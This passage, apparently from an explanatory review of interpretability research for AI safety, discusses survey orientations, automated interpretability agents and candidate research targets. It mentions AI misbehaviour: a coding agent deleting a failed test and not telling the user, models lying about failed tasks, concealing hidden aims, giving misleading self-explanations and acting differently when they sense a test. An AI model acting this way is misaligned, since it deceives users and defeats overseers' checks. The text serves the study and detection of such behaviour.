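Research teams also look for the root causes of bad behaviour. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its code has failed and doesn't tell the user. Investigators could rerun the episode 100 times from just before the deletion, then another 100 times with a sentence about a deadline removed. If the agent deletes the test in 40 of the first set but only five of the second, the deadline probably contributes to the behaviour. They could then look for a representation of pressure in the model, suppress it and see whether the deletions become rarer. To find out why the model learned to respond to pressure by cheating,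 they would still have to search the training data or train a model without the suspect examples.

Sina reports that AI research agents have made initial progress in locating the components involved in some alignment problems. Lindsey also wants public explanations of misalignment to be understandable, which further constrains this work. A graph with 1,000 connections might be correct but useless to a regulator who has to decide whether a developer has fixed the problem.

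The team continues to do basic science on how models think and how they generalise, meaning how what they learn in training affects their behaviour in situations that training didn't cover. If researchers understood emergent misalignment, for instance, they might be able to predict it before training a model. This work is the least closely connected to an 18-month deadline, though basic research can pay off quickly. The Jacobian lens, for example, appeared in July with the workspace theory, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey had improved it by October.

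A short horizon favours problems for which researchers already have a tool. The circuit behind test awareness, for example, could easily take longer than 18 months to trace if it depends on attention, which current graphs capture poorly. A short horizon is reasonable for a team whose company keeps releasing new models. It becomes riskier if every well-funded team chooses it, because then nobody will have built the slower tools when the quick ones stop working.

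### Six orientations

In their survey, Barez and colleagues sort the field into six orientations, which they define by goals and assumptions, not by methods.

| Orientation | Goal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Progress on measurable stand-ins for safety problems | Can leave the mechanism unexplained |
| Ambitious | A complete, tested account of a network's computation | Very expensive, and current tools fall far short |
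| Developmental | A mathematical account of how abilities form during training | Explains learning, but doesn't mainly try to predict or change behaviour |
| Across time | Predicting and preventing bad behaviour during training | Has to identify causes precisely enough to change them |
| Introspective | Models that accurately explain themselves | A fluent explanation can be false |
| Automated | Analysis by AI systems instead of people | One system's mistakes can spread to every result |

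The two orientations that study training are easy to confuse. Developmental researchers might track the local learning coefficient, a measure of a network's effective complexity. It can change even when the loss doesn't, and so distinguish two networks that predict equally well. Researchers who work across time care more about intervening. For example, developers can filter hazardous information out of the training data, so that the model needs substantially more further training to learn it later. Filtering looks more attractive after Shone and Dunlap's results on unlearning.

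Introspective methods are the easiest to use, because anyone can ask a model to explain its behavior. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to disclose hidden aims did so with high accuracy. But a model's explanations can also be plausible inventions, change when someone rephrases the question, or be deliberately misleading. The survey recommends testing self-reports by intervention. For example, if a model attributes its answer to a hint, researchers can replace its representation of the hint and see whether the answer changes. This test can support an admission but not a denial of hidden aims, because a denial doesn't identify a representation to replace.

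Anthropic's new programme combines several orientations. Its monitoring is pragmatic, its research on generalisation belongs partly with the work across time, and it uses agents to automate some of the investigation.

### Choosing among them, and judging the result

Barez and colleagues don't rank the orientations. They think the choice should depend on the research objective, where people will use the model, the available resources and which kinds of uncertainty are tolerable.

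If a developer finds, six weeks before releasing a model, that it sometimes lies about failed tasks, a pragmatic project makes sense. The team needs a way to detect the lies, and can do without knowing the mechanism if the detector works on new cases. A university group with three years and a small open model could study how the habit forms during training, and would probably learn more about its cause. Neither project would be enough for the developer to claim that its model has *no* hidden aims. Only researchers with the ambitious orientation are trying to support such a claim, and they can't do so yet.

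Another consideration in the survey is whether a simpler method would work as well. This test would have ruled out several uses of sparse autoencoders in 2025. It should also apply to each new target, since an important problem may not require looking inside the model.

The survey also discusses how to judge an explanation, including its validity, faithfulness, causal relevance and robustness. Suppose researchers claim that a certain direction represents a model's belief that it is being tested. They might check that the direction responds to tests and not just to fiction, that the model's own computation uses it, that suppressing it changes behaviour, and that these results hold for unfamiliar tests. A direction could pass some of these checks and fail others. Barez and colleagues consider evaluation and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems, and AI agents have made them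 more urgent.

### When inspection becomes cheap

At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need four centuries to inspect the five million neurons of a large model. A thousand AI agents working around the clock could do it in about 35 days. Researchers who could afford that would no longer have to guess which neurons to examine first.

Agents can already do much of the practical work. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system with a library of 32 interpretability methods, in which separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify the results and revise the hypotheses. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents reviewed the literature, fixed software problems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers, while people helped mainly with logistics.

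The agents' conclusions were less impressive. In one of these case studies, a human expert objected that the agents had generalised from limited experiments, calling it "a huge leap". In their own final review, the agents recognised part of the problem, which was that a null result on six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the broader negative claim.

Work on interpretability itself shows a similar gap. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agent set-ups on 20 tasks with sparse autoencoders. The agents came close to an expert baseline at telling concepts apart in a model's activations, but were well behind at using features to steer the model. The successful investigations were set apart by rigorous hypothesis testing, informative counterexamples and correct interpretation of the results, not by more exploration. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic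 Interpretability?* (2026) similarly suggests that reliable explanations also depend on designing good tests and writing code that runs them properly, and that coming up with hypotheses may not be the main bottleneck.

These results weaken an assumption behind the automated orientation, that manual analysis is what limits the field. Manual analysis did limit much of the early work on circuits. But once agents do the analysis, the field is short of known answers to compare with theirs, and of people who can check the findings that have no known answer.

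Research teams can test an agent by giving it a circuit that people have already explained and comparing the two explanations. Fewer circuits are suitable for this than it seems, because the model behind the agent may have memorised the published explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.1 and found signs that the model had memorised published findings, including those about the two-name sentences in GPT-2 small. Claude's output while analysing that circuit didn't mention that the task was familiar. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also showed signs of having memorised the task. On other tasks, Claude's guesses about what components do were often very close to the published explanations.

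The published accounts are also incomplete. An agent could lose marks for finding a real part of the two-name circuit that Wang and colleagues missed, while one that recited their list would score well. Comparing only the final explanations also doesn't show whether the agent ran a sensible experiment or made a lucky guess. One solution, used in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, is to test agents on partly artificial circuits, where the testers know what each component does and the agent can't have read the answer. Success on such circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

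Human checking doesn't get cheaper at the same rate. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of automated explanations, for instance 5%, without knowing which ones other checks have flagged or approved. For five million neurons, that is 250,000 explanations, which would take one person about 21 years of full-time work at ten minutes each. The review would give a good estimate of the overall error rate, but if 10% of the explanations were wrong, about 475,000 errors would remain among the unreviewed ones.

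An automated pipeline can also have several models explain the same neuron, send disagreements to a person, and test a fraction of the explanations by patching. Comparing their explanations won't catch a mistake that all the models share. Barez and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers use automated interpretability to improve the models that do the next round of interpretability. The scores could then keep rising without the explanations getting any better.

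This changes which projects are worth doing first. In 2022, researchers looked for behaviours simple enough to inspect by hand. With agents, they can search widely at the start and save their own time for findings that someone can check independently, such as a fault that should be visible in the training data or a prediction about an untested prompt. Models with planted behaviours also become more valuable, because researchers can use them to measure how often an agent is wrong. The danger is that researchers will again choose what suits their methods and neglect hidden aims that developed naturally. Auditors would most want to know about those aims, but there is no known answer to check the findings against.

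Easier inspection could also revive the older aim of understanding models completely. Cammarata wants researchers to run experiments on neurons and circuits "at agentic scale". Shone and Dunlap have already used a Claude agent to choose some of their neurons, based on the passages that activated them, automatic descriptions and lens readings. Anthropic has moved away from full decomposition just as part of that work is becoming much easier. Its decision still makes sense if the main constraint is checking explanations, but the case for it would weaken if agents learned to validate their own.

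### Candidate targets

The table compares six possible targets. Companies rarely publish the size of their models, so the last column uses capability as a rough guide to size where necessary. A target counts as having worked on a model if an intervention or an independent check supported at least one finding, which is a fairly lenient standard.

| Target | Who proposes it | Safety question | How to check a finding | Largest model so far |
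|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test awareness | Anthropic; Nanda's team at DeepMind | Would the model behave worse if it thought the situation was real? | Suppress the awareness, use random directions as a control, and compare with behaviour outside tests | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Unspoken reasoning | Lindsey; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | What is the model considering that it doesn't write down? | Swap the concept and see whether the answer changes; vary the prompt; compare with other tools | Claude Opus 4.6 |
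| Personas | Miles Wang and colleagues; Runjin Chen and colleagues | Has narrow training changed the model's character more broadly? | Add and subtract the direction, then test unrelated subjects | GPT-4o |
| Hidden goals | Hubinger; Marks and colleagues | Does the model have an aim that its answers conceal? | Blind audits of models with planted aims, including some models without any | Llama 3.3 70B and a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with planted aims only |
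| Single neurons | Cammarata; Shone and Dunlap | Which existing functions has new training reused? | Predict activations on new text, including near misses, then change the neuron | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in published experiments; Cammarata also reports results at trillions of parameters |
| General mechanisms, such as attention | Gao; Bushnaq and colleagues | Why did the model use this information, and will a safety method keep working? | Remove or replace parts of the circuit, and predict errors in other models | Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, for part of one skill; graphs that mostly omit attention have explained an error by Claude Opus 4.6 |
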